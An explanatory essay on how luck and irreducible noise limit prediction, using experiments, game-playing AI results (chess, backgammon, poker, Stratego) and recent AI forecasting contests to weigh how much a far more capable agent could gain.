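In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that came close to rerunning history. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some couldn't see what others had downloaded. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and similar listeners, so any difference in a song's success between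 worlds was luck in the sense used for golf.

Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the others could finish at almost any rank. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people choosing alone, but it came first in one group whose members could see each other's choices and 40th in another.

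The situation itself, more than the observer, limited prediction here. A record company with a perfect measure of each song's appeal still could not have known which world it was in. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival might have done better, but nobody could have collected that information beforehand.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked how well they could predict how many times people would share a post on Twitter. Their data consisted of 852 million posts containing links, from 51 million users. They trained their models on three weeks of posts and tested them on the following week.

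Information about the content alone explained less than 5 per cent of the variance. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20 per cent, and adding how widely people had shared the user's earlier posts raised this to 42 per cent. The highest figure was 48 per cent, for posts with complete information. The user's past success alone explained almost as much as all the information combined, which led Martin and colleagues to suspect that most of the remaining variance was chance.

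That does not follow for the content, because their models used little more than the website, the subject and how earlier posts with the same link had done. A joke and a dull remark about the same subject could look identical to the models, so some of the limit may have come from the data and methods.

To estimate how much luck comes from the world rather than from the observer's ignorance, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which each person who shared a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. If all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew exactly who started a post and how contagious it was could explain 93 per cent of the variance in how far posts spread. If contagiousness varied by 15 per cent between posts, the figure fell to 60 per cent, probably because the most contagious posts spread widely but by very different amounts.

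These ceilings assume that each person's decision to share is a random draw. In reality, that decision depends on what the person likes and whether they are online, and an observer could learn some of this. The 60 per cent ceiling therefore applies to an observer who knows about the post and its author but not about the audience.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, organisers led by Salganik gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. Teams then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld the answers for some families to test the predictions, and published the results for 160 teams in 2020.

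The best predictions explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four pieces of information did nearly as well. Better methods would probably not have helped much with these data, since many teams tried different methods and got similar results.

But the challenge can't show how much of the prediction error came from limited data and how much from outcomes being inherently unpredictable. A few thousand families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables combine, and surveys miss much of what goes on in a home. Six years also passed between the last data collected and the outcomes, long enough for a parent to lose a job or a child to change schools. Better records at age nine might have made some of those events predictable, but not all of them.

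### Trading on tomorrow's news

Between 2010 and 2015, a group of hackers broke into the three largest American newswires and read companies' earnings announcements hours before publication. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that the hackers and the traders working with them made more than $100 million. The resulting price changes were still good or bad luck for investors who had not seen the announcements early.

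Even so, the traders could not reliably tell from an announcement how the share price would move. Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, examined more than 1,000 of the announcements they traded on. After allowing for how easy each share was to trade, only 31 per cent of the trades were in the tenths of announcements with the most extreme price changes. If that means the top and bottom tenths, random choices would have put 20 per cent there. Investors had often expected something different from what analysts forecast, or disagreed about what the news meant. The traders also reduced their own advantage by trading. Akey and colleagues found that once the news was public, prices reacted about 15 per cent less to a given surprise if hackers had seen it early, because the hackers' trading had already moved prices.

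People with less specific news did much worse. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment by the investors Victor Haghani and James White. They gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each and showed them front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 past days, with the market prices blacked out. The players could then bet on American shares and government bonds as if before each day's trading, but knowing the next morning's headlines.

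The players picked the right direction in only 51.5 per cent of about 2,000 trades. Their average gain was 3.2 per cent, but 45 per cent of them lost money and 16 per cent went bust. They were right more often on bonds (56 per cent) than on shares (48 per cent), but traded shares more often.

The players also bet too much. The rules let them take positions many times larger than their money, and on about 30 per cent of trading days their positions were more than 20 times their money. At 60 times, a market move of 1.7 per cent against them would wipe them out, and moves of that size were common on the days in the game. Haghani and White calculate that steady bets of 6 times the player's money on shares and 8 times on bonds would have raised the average gain to 10 per cent with the same guesses, and nobody would have gone bust.

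Five experienced traders did far better. They were right 63 per cent of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily only on some of the others. All five made money, with an average gain of 130 per cent and a median of 60 per cent. But Haghani and White chose them for their success, and the five made only about 100 trades between them, so the 63 per cent has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. Haghani and White credit the traders' results mostly to the size of their bets.

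The headlines' value therefore depends on the reader. Haghani and White estimate that a typically cautious investor who could guess right 60 per cent of the time should pay up to 21 per cent of their wealth for 15 such front pages. By the same method, an investor who was right only as often as the students should pay about 0.5 per cent.

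## What a far stronger player gains in games with chance

Computer programs already play several games far better than any person, so games can show how much a competitor gains from skill beyond the human range. Hans Berliner, who wrote an early backgammon program, notes in *Backgammon AI* that precise rules let a program play people under controlled conditions. But a program's win rate depends on both how much luck affects the results and how much room the best human players leave for improvement. These factors combine differently in chess, backgammon, poker and Stratego.

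### Chess with a piece missing

On even terms, a strong chess engine wins almost every game against a person. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that even an early version of Leela, an open-source engine, took 40 of 44 points from a grandmaster. Later versions are much stronger, but once an engine scores near 100 per cent, its score can barely rise any further. "Odds" games, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, can still measure the gap, because the handicap that makes the match even shows how far ahead the engine is.

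Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds, nine months apart, against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara won the first easily. The developers then trained a network for odds games, and Awonder Liang lost the second. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela beat a third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, by a wider margin. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, gives the score of a much slower match before its last game. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at blitz (games in which each side has only a few minutes). The last two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

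| Engine gives up | Opponent | Speed | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara | Mostly blitz | 3 out of 10 |
| Knight | Liang | Mostly blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes each | 15 out of 18 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes each | 3 out of the first 7 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players, about half of them titled masters | 90 minutes each | 22 out of 31 |
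| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

Xiong was the only player to beat the engine overall at the last handicap, and several other grandmasters tried.

The results depend heavily on how much time the players have. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the engine scored 75 per cent at rook odds in blitz, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,900. In the slow games in Jerusalem it performed at about 2,300. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games the engine would be evenly matched with a person rated about 2,400 at rook odds, or with a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 at knight odds.

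How much a stronger player can gain also depends on the opponent. A perfect player given an extra rook would presumably beat any engine every time. The engine can recover against people because they make mistakes in complicated positions, so it avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the board full. Nobody in Jerusalem beat it with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as judged by another engine.

### Backgammon: dice and little headroom

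In 1979 Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, by 7–1, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Luck with the dice can easily decide a single match that short.

Backgammon programs now grade players by their mistakes. They estimate a player's prospects, or "equity", before and after each move. Free Range Statistics' *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) explains that players usually call a loss of 0.080 in equity a blunder, while a lucky roll that gains 0.300 is a "joker". One such roll therefore more than makes up for three blunders of that size.

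The best human backgammon players make few blunders. Backgammon Galore describes a study that added up several programs' errors over 500 games. Jellyfish, a program about as good as the best human players, lost 28.7 points through errors, or about 0.06 a game, when an ordinary win is worth 1. The study ignored small errors, so the true loss is somewhat higher, but a flawless opponent would still gain little from each game.

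Ratings suggest the same. *eXtreme Gammon*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the rating equivalents used by the leading program, which run from 2,162 to 2,240 for players of world-champion class. The top figure is for someone who makes no errors by the program's own judgement. Backgammon sites commonly use a version of the Elo formula that gives a lead more weight in longer matches:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

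where D is the lead and N is the number of points needed to win the match. If the equivalents are on that scale, a flawless player has a lead of 78 points over someone at the bottom of the class. That gives a 52 per cent chance of winning a one-point match and 61 per cent in a 25-point match lasting several hours.

### Poker: a verdict from few hands

In 2017 Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, beat four professionals by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it used aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not make at the time. People had therefore not discovered some profitable ways of playing. But if luck affected results as much as it does among ordinary online players, Libratus would be ahead after 100 hands only about 57 per cent of the time. Results probably vary more in two-player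 games, which would make that figure lower.

The match took 20 days, as Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, recall. Researchers can reach a verdict sooner by subtracting luck that they can measure. Suppose a program and its opponent have each bet 100 big blinds, with one card to come, and the program has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60. If it wins 100, the card was worth 40 more than expected, and if it loses 100, the card cost it 160. Subtracting the luck leaves 60 either way. In general,

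corrected result = actual result − sum of (estimated value after each card − average estimated value over all the cards that could have come)

Each term in brackets averages zero over the possible cards, so the correction favours neither side even if the estimates of value are poor, though poor estimates remove less luck.

Correcting for the cards in this way cuts the standard deviation in two-player no-limit poker by up to 23 per cent, which removes about 40 per cent of the variance. Cloud and Laber could predict less than 2 per cent of the variance from the cards alone. The correction removes more because it also uses the betting, and a lucky last card matters far more in a big pot.

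*AIVAT* (2016) introduced a stronger method that also corrects for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know their probabilities. It averages over all the hands the program could have held, because the opponents can't see its cards and would have acted the same way if it had held others. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so the researchers need only a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found almost the same reduction, 68 per cent, when a program played against itself.

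Pluribus played 10,000 hands at six-player tables with five professionals in 2019 and finished with a loss, but correcting for luck gave it a win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Without the correction, the standard error would be 8.5 if luck were as large as it is among online players, and a program with a true win rate of 4.8 would finish behind nearly three times in ten. The loss was therefore not very surprising, but the corrected win rate is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player.

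Kim and Sandholm warn that researchers must set their estimates of value before they see the results. When they fitted the estimates to the Pluribus hands afterwards, all 14 players appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Their refinement gives less weight to uncertain estimates and needs up to 43 per cent fewer hands, but it may introduce some bias.

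### Why perfect poker does not win the most

Libratus aimed for a balanced strategy, or Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game if the players alternate seats. Suppose the pot is $100 and one player may bet another $100. That player's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worse than the opponent's. The table shows the player's average gain if they always bet the unbeatable hands and bluff with some of the losing ones.

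| Bad hands the player bluffs with | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $50 |
| Half | $75 | $75 |
| All | $50 | $100 |

The balanced strategy is to bluff with half the bad hands, which earns $75 whatever the opponent does. A player who notices that the opponent always calls can stop bluffing and earn $100, but risks earning only $50 if the opponent stops calling.

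In real poker, many mistakes, such as folding a hand that can't lose, lose money even against a balanced strategy. Libratus could therefore win heavily without exploiting anyone's habits, though a player who knew the opponents' weaknesses could have won more. With three or more players, a balanced strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, because two opponents can play in ways that help each other at the third player's expense, even without meaning to. The case for Pluribus's strength therefore rested on its results rather than on such a guarantee.

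### Stratego: hidden pieces without dice

Since Pluribus, researchers have moved on to games with much more hidden information. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights. Stratego has no dice, but good players arrange their pieces and bluff partly at random, because opponents could use a pattern to guess what is hidden. Competent players therefore beat top players more often than they do in chess.

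DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform in 2022. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well at the World Championship. In demonstration games there the next year, it won 19 and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

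Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 World Championship. Players described it as "preternaturally lucky" because its gambles kept paying off and it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place, though some of this apparent luck was presumably skill.

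The results were closer in Barrage, a shorter and noisier version with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. It lost more than a quarter of the games, but at that rate it would win a 50-game series more than 99 per cent of the time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar margins in an online war game with hidden armies. The program won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other.

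### Noise and headroom compared

| Game | Where chance comes from | Program's result in one contest | In a long match | Headroom above the best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Lapses and unfamiliar positions | Wins nearly every even game | Near certain to win | Large |
| Backgammon | Dice | 52% in a one-point match | 61% in a 25-point match | Small |
| Two-player poker | Cards and random bluffs | At most about 57% after 100 hands | Near certain after 120,000 hands | Considerable |
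| Stratego | Hidden pieces and random play | Scores 85% | Near certain over 20 games | Large |
| Barrage Stratego | The same, with fewer pieces | Scores 67% | Over 99% in 50 games | Considerable |

The scores for Barrage and for a long backgammon match are similar, but a game of Barrage is much shorter. Two players could play about 20 games of Barrage in the four or five hours that a 25-point backgammon match takes. At the rate above, Ataraxos would be ahead after those 20 games about 95 per cent of the time, while the flawless backgammon player would win the match 61 per cent of the time.

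The amount of chance in a game therefore doesn't determine how far a player can surpass the best humans. Poker and Barrage involve a lot of chance, but programs have become considerably better at them than the best people. Tic-tac-toe involves no chance, but no program can surpass the best people because they already play it perfectly.

### What more computing power bought

In a 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months and algorithms had also improved exponentially, but chess engines' Elo ratings had risen linearly, by about 50 points a year for more than 30 years. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only steady improvement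 in the machines it designs, not an explosion.

Some readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it is really exponential growth. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that an exponential version would predict results equally well, but thinks Elo is the natural measure because chess organisations chose it. Whichever scale is used, an engine that starts level with the world champion and gains 50 Elo points a year will, after 12 years, score 97 per cent against a champion as strong as the first.

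Felten also expected progress to level off within a few years, because no one can play better than perfectly. An engine that makes an error on 1 per cent of its moves, in games of 50 moves, averages one error every two games, so it plays at least half its games perfectly. If it breaks even in those and loses the rest, it scores 25 per cent against a perfect player, who is therefore rated at most about 200 points higher. Felten cited an estimated rating of 3,600 for perfect play, when the best engines were rated 3,400 to 3,500.

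The top engines still differ in strength. TalkChess' *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reports a 59–41 score in the final of a leading engine championship, which implies a rating gap of about 60 points, though the result does not show how far either engine is from perfection. The odds matches are better evidence against a general levelling-off in engine strength. Leela went from losing to Navara to beating Liang six years after Felten's forecast. An engine can be close to the limit in even games and still have much to gain when it starts a knight down.

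Strength does not depend on computing power alone. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, about one five-hundredth of what DeepNash cost, and played far better. Felten's graph is good evidence that chess ratings became steadily harder to raise, but weak evidence about machines that design machines, and Felten himself says nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

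### How far games resemble business and politics

Sokota and colleagues recommend their methods for problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Ataraxos learned from 163 million practice games, each with a definite result. Nobody can rehearse a company launch or a peace negotiation that way. Each happens once, the results arrive years later, and people may not agree on what counts as winning. A commenter on Felten's second post made a similar point about chess and Go, where players see the whole board and choose from a fixed set of moves. Poker and Stratego show that programs can cope without seeing everything, but those games still have fixed moves and a clear winner.

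Rules also give both sides equal resources. Niemeijer and Ataraxos had the same 40 pieces, while a new company may face a rival with a thousand times its money. Odds chess is a closer comparison because the stronger player starts with less. Skill made up for a missing rook against most opponents, but less reliably when those opponents had time to think.

But the rules restrict the stronger player too. An engine that is a rook down can't borrow a rook, recruit allies or switch to a game that suits it better. People in business and politics often can do such things, so game results could understate what a far more capable competitor would gain in those fields, though they could also overstate it.

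## Whether an unpredictable world would limit a far smarter agent

Poker programs beat professionals despite the luck of the cards, but outside games chance may matter so much that a far smarter agent would gain little. Barak and Edelman argue this about long-range planning. They doubt that an AI's plans would be much better than people's when the plans take years to carry out, though they accept that AI will overtake people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and assume for the sake of argument that it will learn to make such plans.

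They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can tell whether the strategy was good until it has played out. They expect forecasts of such results to get worse the further ahead they look, as weather forecasts do, until the best possible forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI would be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They add that Swedish doctors outscore chief executives and politicians on the army's test, but this is weak evidence, since executives' pay keeps rising with their scores.

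Long plans are also hard to learn. Suppose an AI system learns by trial and error, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, but a 200-step task only about once in 28,500 attempts, so it will rarely have a success to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which a company can't do.

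The length of a plan matters less when there is no noise. A reader of the essay cites the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. AI has become very good at mathematics, which often requires long chains of reasoning. Noah Smith's 2026 essay in Noahpinion opens with an AI model disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

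Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is easier to test. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations let AI far outperform people. In many tasks, they say, the unavoidable error is high and people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software.

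In posts from March 2026, François Chollet argued for a limit on minds rather than on the world. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio" with an upper bound, which smart people approach but do not quite reach. But a system with limited efficiency can still produce more if it uses more input. A power station can't turn more than 100 per cent of its heat into electricity, but it can burn more fuel. Similarly, an AI system can read more, remember more and think for longer than any person. Chollet accepts that machines have these advantages, but replies that people can get most of them from external tools.

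### Why AI could matter even at a human ceiling

Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds. He had suggested a year earlier that people are close to the maximum at some kinds of judgement, which would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart about where to get lunch. Smith also notes that AI's successes have so far come with decent but unremarkable productivity growth and little disruption to jobs. Greater intelligence may still be useful, however, because the limited effects could have other causes. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames bottlenecks such as governance.

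Smith expects large gains even if AI never becomes much smarter than people, partly because companies can add AI agents by investing in data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on falling birth rates. AI could also spread know-how that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Different employees know different parts of the countless small tricks this takes, so no rival can steal the skill. Smith thinks AI could use cameras and sensors to record such tricks in other factories, then suggest improvements much faster than people do. The factories would still have to test these suggestions, and many would fail.

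Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that there are "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for AI to use. Researchers never found simple laws of language, yet AI models use language fluently. If economies and politics also follow such patterns, AI could reduce some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible. Smith says Chollet would then be wrong too, because people can combine their knowledge only in pieces small enough to explain to one another. However, language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and there have been far fewer wars and elections to learn from.

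### Ways around the noise

An agent can choose to compete where luck matters less. A poker player can look for weak opponents, and an AI could work on software or science, where a test or a proof soon shows whether it has succeeded. Repeated attempts are also more useful when results can be checked. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one works, and a proof checker can pick it out. Producing 300 business strategies helps less if nobody can tell which one is good.

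Barak and Edelman agree that AI will excel at work of this kind, but they expect people to have the same tools. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing against one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm's remaining advantage is in strategy, where Barak and Edelman think intelligence helps least. People could also use AI to write provably secure software, which would make hacking less rewarding for a hostile AI.

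This depends on what the human still contributes. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since engines improved sharply after AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. The same could happen in business if AI becomes the better strategist, or if waiting for a person's approval does more harm than the person's judgement does good. Barak and Edelman reply that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people could ask a much cleverer system to explain itself. That works for proofs and bridge designs, but by their own definition nobody can check a long-term strategy with confidence in advance.

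An agent can also reduce uncertainty by acting instead of predicting. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Suppose a quantity moves up or down each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 days without correction, the standard deviation is 10, because the daily variances add up. If someone cancels the error every 25 days, the standard deviation never exceeds 5, and if they cancel it every day, it never exceeds 1. An agent that reacts faster therefore faces less uncertainty, even if it forecasts no better than anyone else.

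But reacting quickly may not take much intelligence. A reader points out in a comment on Noahpinion that most control systems correct deviations with simple rules, without a deep understanding of the machine. The reader thinks AI has brought only marginal benefits even in fusion reactors. Some decisions, such as starting a war, also can't be corrected. And a rival, unlike a machine, can respond to every move and may be using AI to do it.

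Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, says a smarter reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. An agent can get new facts by running experiments, and a smarter one should choose better experiments. It would still have to wait for the results, which could take years in a long medical trial.

Running many copies would let an AI repeat a small edge thousands of times, as a good hitter does over a season. A thousand copies could advise a thousand companies at once, for example. The copies would share the same blind spots, though, so their errors would not average out as independent luck does. Repetition also gives opponents more chances to study a strategy and adapt, although that may not be enough. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the Stratego program Ataraxos and still lost heavily. Some prizes, such as winning a national election, come up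 too rarely for repetition to help much.

Human results may be a poor guide to how a mind far outside the human range would perform. This is a good reason not to infer a ceiling from human records, but it is not evidence that gains above the human range are large. Chaos would also limit how well any mind could predict, however capable it was. Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean people are close to them.

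He supports this with the record of "superforecasters", the most accurate people in a large forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. If chaos had limited the others, they would have needed far more precise knowledge of the present to triple their horizon. The formula for the forecast horizon implies that someone whose initial error was a hundredth of the tolerable error would have had to cut it to a millionth of the tolerable error. The superforecasters had no such advantage in measuring the present, so they must have made better use of what they knew.

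Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the ceiling on accuracy. The superforecasters may have been closer to it, and accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. But even a low ceiling can leave room for good decisions. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain but say the best moves reliably improve the chance of success.

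### AI in forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about political forecasting is now being tested. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged them close to human performance. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since been working with the company whose system came third in the spring. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP.

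With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins a Cup. Comparing teams on the same questions is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving the right answer about 22 per cent more probability, for example 61 per cent instead of 50. The last column of the table converts each gap in this way.

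| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals' probability when the bots say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from a 6.5-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The result also depends on using the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

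A shared ceiling would produce a tie, because two teams that make the best possible use of the same information must score the same. A tie also occurs when one competitor is in the middle of overtaking another. The earlier scores don't settle which explanation is right. From the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, the bots gained about 2 points a month. At that pace they would have led by about 7 points in the summer, which is just outside the plausible range and hints at a plateau. But if the trend is measured from the third quarter of 2024, they gained only about half a point a month, which would have put them about 1 point ahead, well within the range.

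A better test would be whether the bots and the professionals give the same probabilities, as forecasters at the ceiling with the same information would. If the two teams score equally well but often disagree, averaging their forecasts should beat both, so neither team can be at the ceiling.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, similarly finds several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. For the first time, one of them also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. This comparison has a weaker human baseline because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

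Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI with people's performance in 2024. It also warns that an AI system that anchors its forecasts to market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even when traders overreact to the news. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve and turned out to be right. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in how AI compares with them. It says AI has not matched its forecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small.

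Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at political forecasting by the end of November 2026. A tie with professionals falls short of that. But if people's forecasting error really is close to the unavoidable minimum, the tie should last as AI systems improve.

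### How much better forecasts could get

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who suspects that those forecasters are already near the limit. In a 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets' errors were only 3 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football, and 6 per cent smaller for film takings.

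Alexander answers that sport is a poor guide to how predictable politics is, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain. Metaculus professionals improve on guessing 50 per cent by about three times as much as the markets did in sport, measured by average squared error. Many political questions are also easier to predict than any football match. For example, a forecast that the United States will not bomb Canada next month is safer than a forecast that the best team will beat the worst.

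He then uses three analogies to estimate how much better than the best people AI could become. For each, he estimates the average probability that the best possible AI would have given to events that a prediction market rated at 50 per cent and that later happened. The other columns are calculated from his estimates, assuming the AI's probabilities are accurate and equally far above and below 50 per cent.

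| The remaining gain is as large as | Average probability for events that happen | The AI's forecasts when the market says 50% | Average profit on a $100 bet at the market price | Lead over the market in Metaculus points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step from simple models to prediction markets | 54% | 64% or 36% | $28 | 4 |
| The step from professional forecasters to the best team | 56% | 67% or 33% | $35 | 6 |
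| The step from the best human chess players to engines | 62% | 74% or 26% | $49 | 13 |

Alexander's conversions are rough, and he admits he relied on AI for some. But they show that a small improvement in average accuracy can mean a large advantage. An AI that gave, on average, a 54 per cent chance to the outcomes that happened would be sorting events that look like coin tosses into those with a 64 per cent chance and those with a 36 per cent chance. A bettor who could do that would get rich, at least until other traders noticed and prices moved.

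The recent contests can't settle the dispute, because a 4-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the summer comparison, and the average lead would be even smaller if many of the questions were easy. Detecting a true 4-point lead with 80 per cent reliability would take about five times as many questions.

These contests also test only how well competitors answer questions someone else has chosen. Alexander expects a better forecaster to also be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody had thought to ask about, such as a pandemic before the first cases. If he is right, two competitors could tie on set questions and still differ greatly in what they would do with their forecasts.
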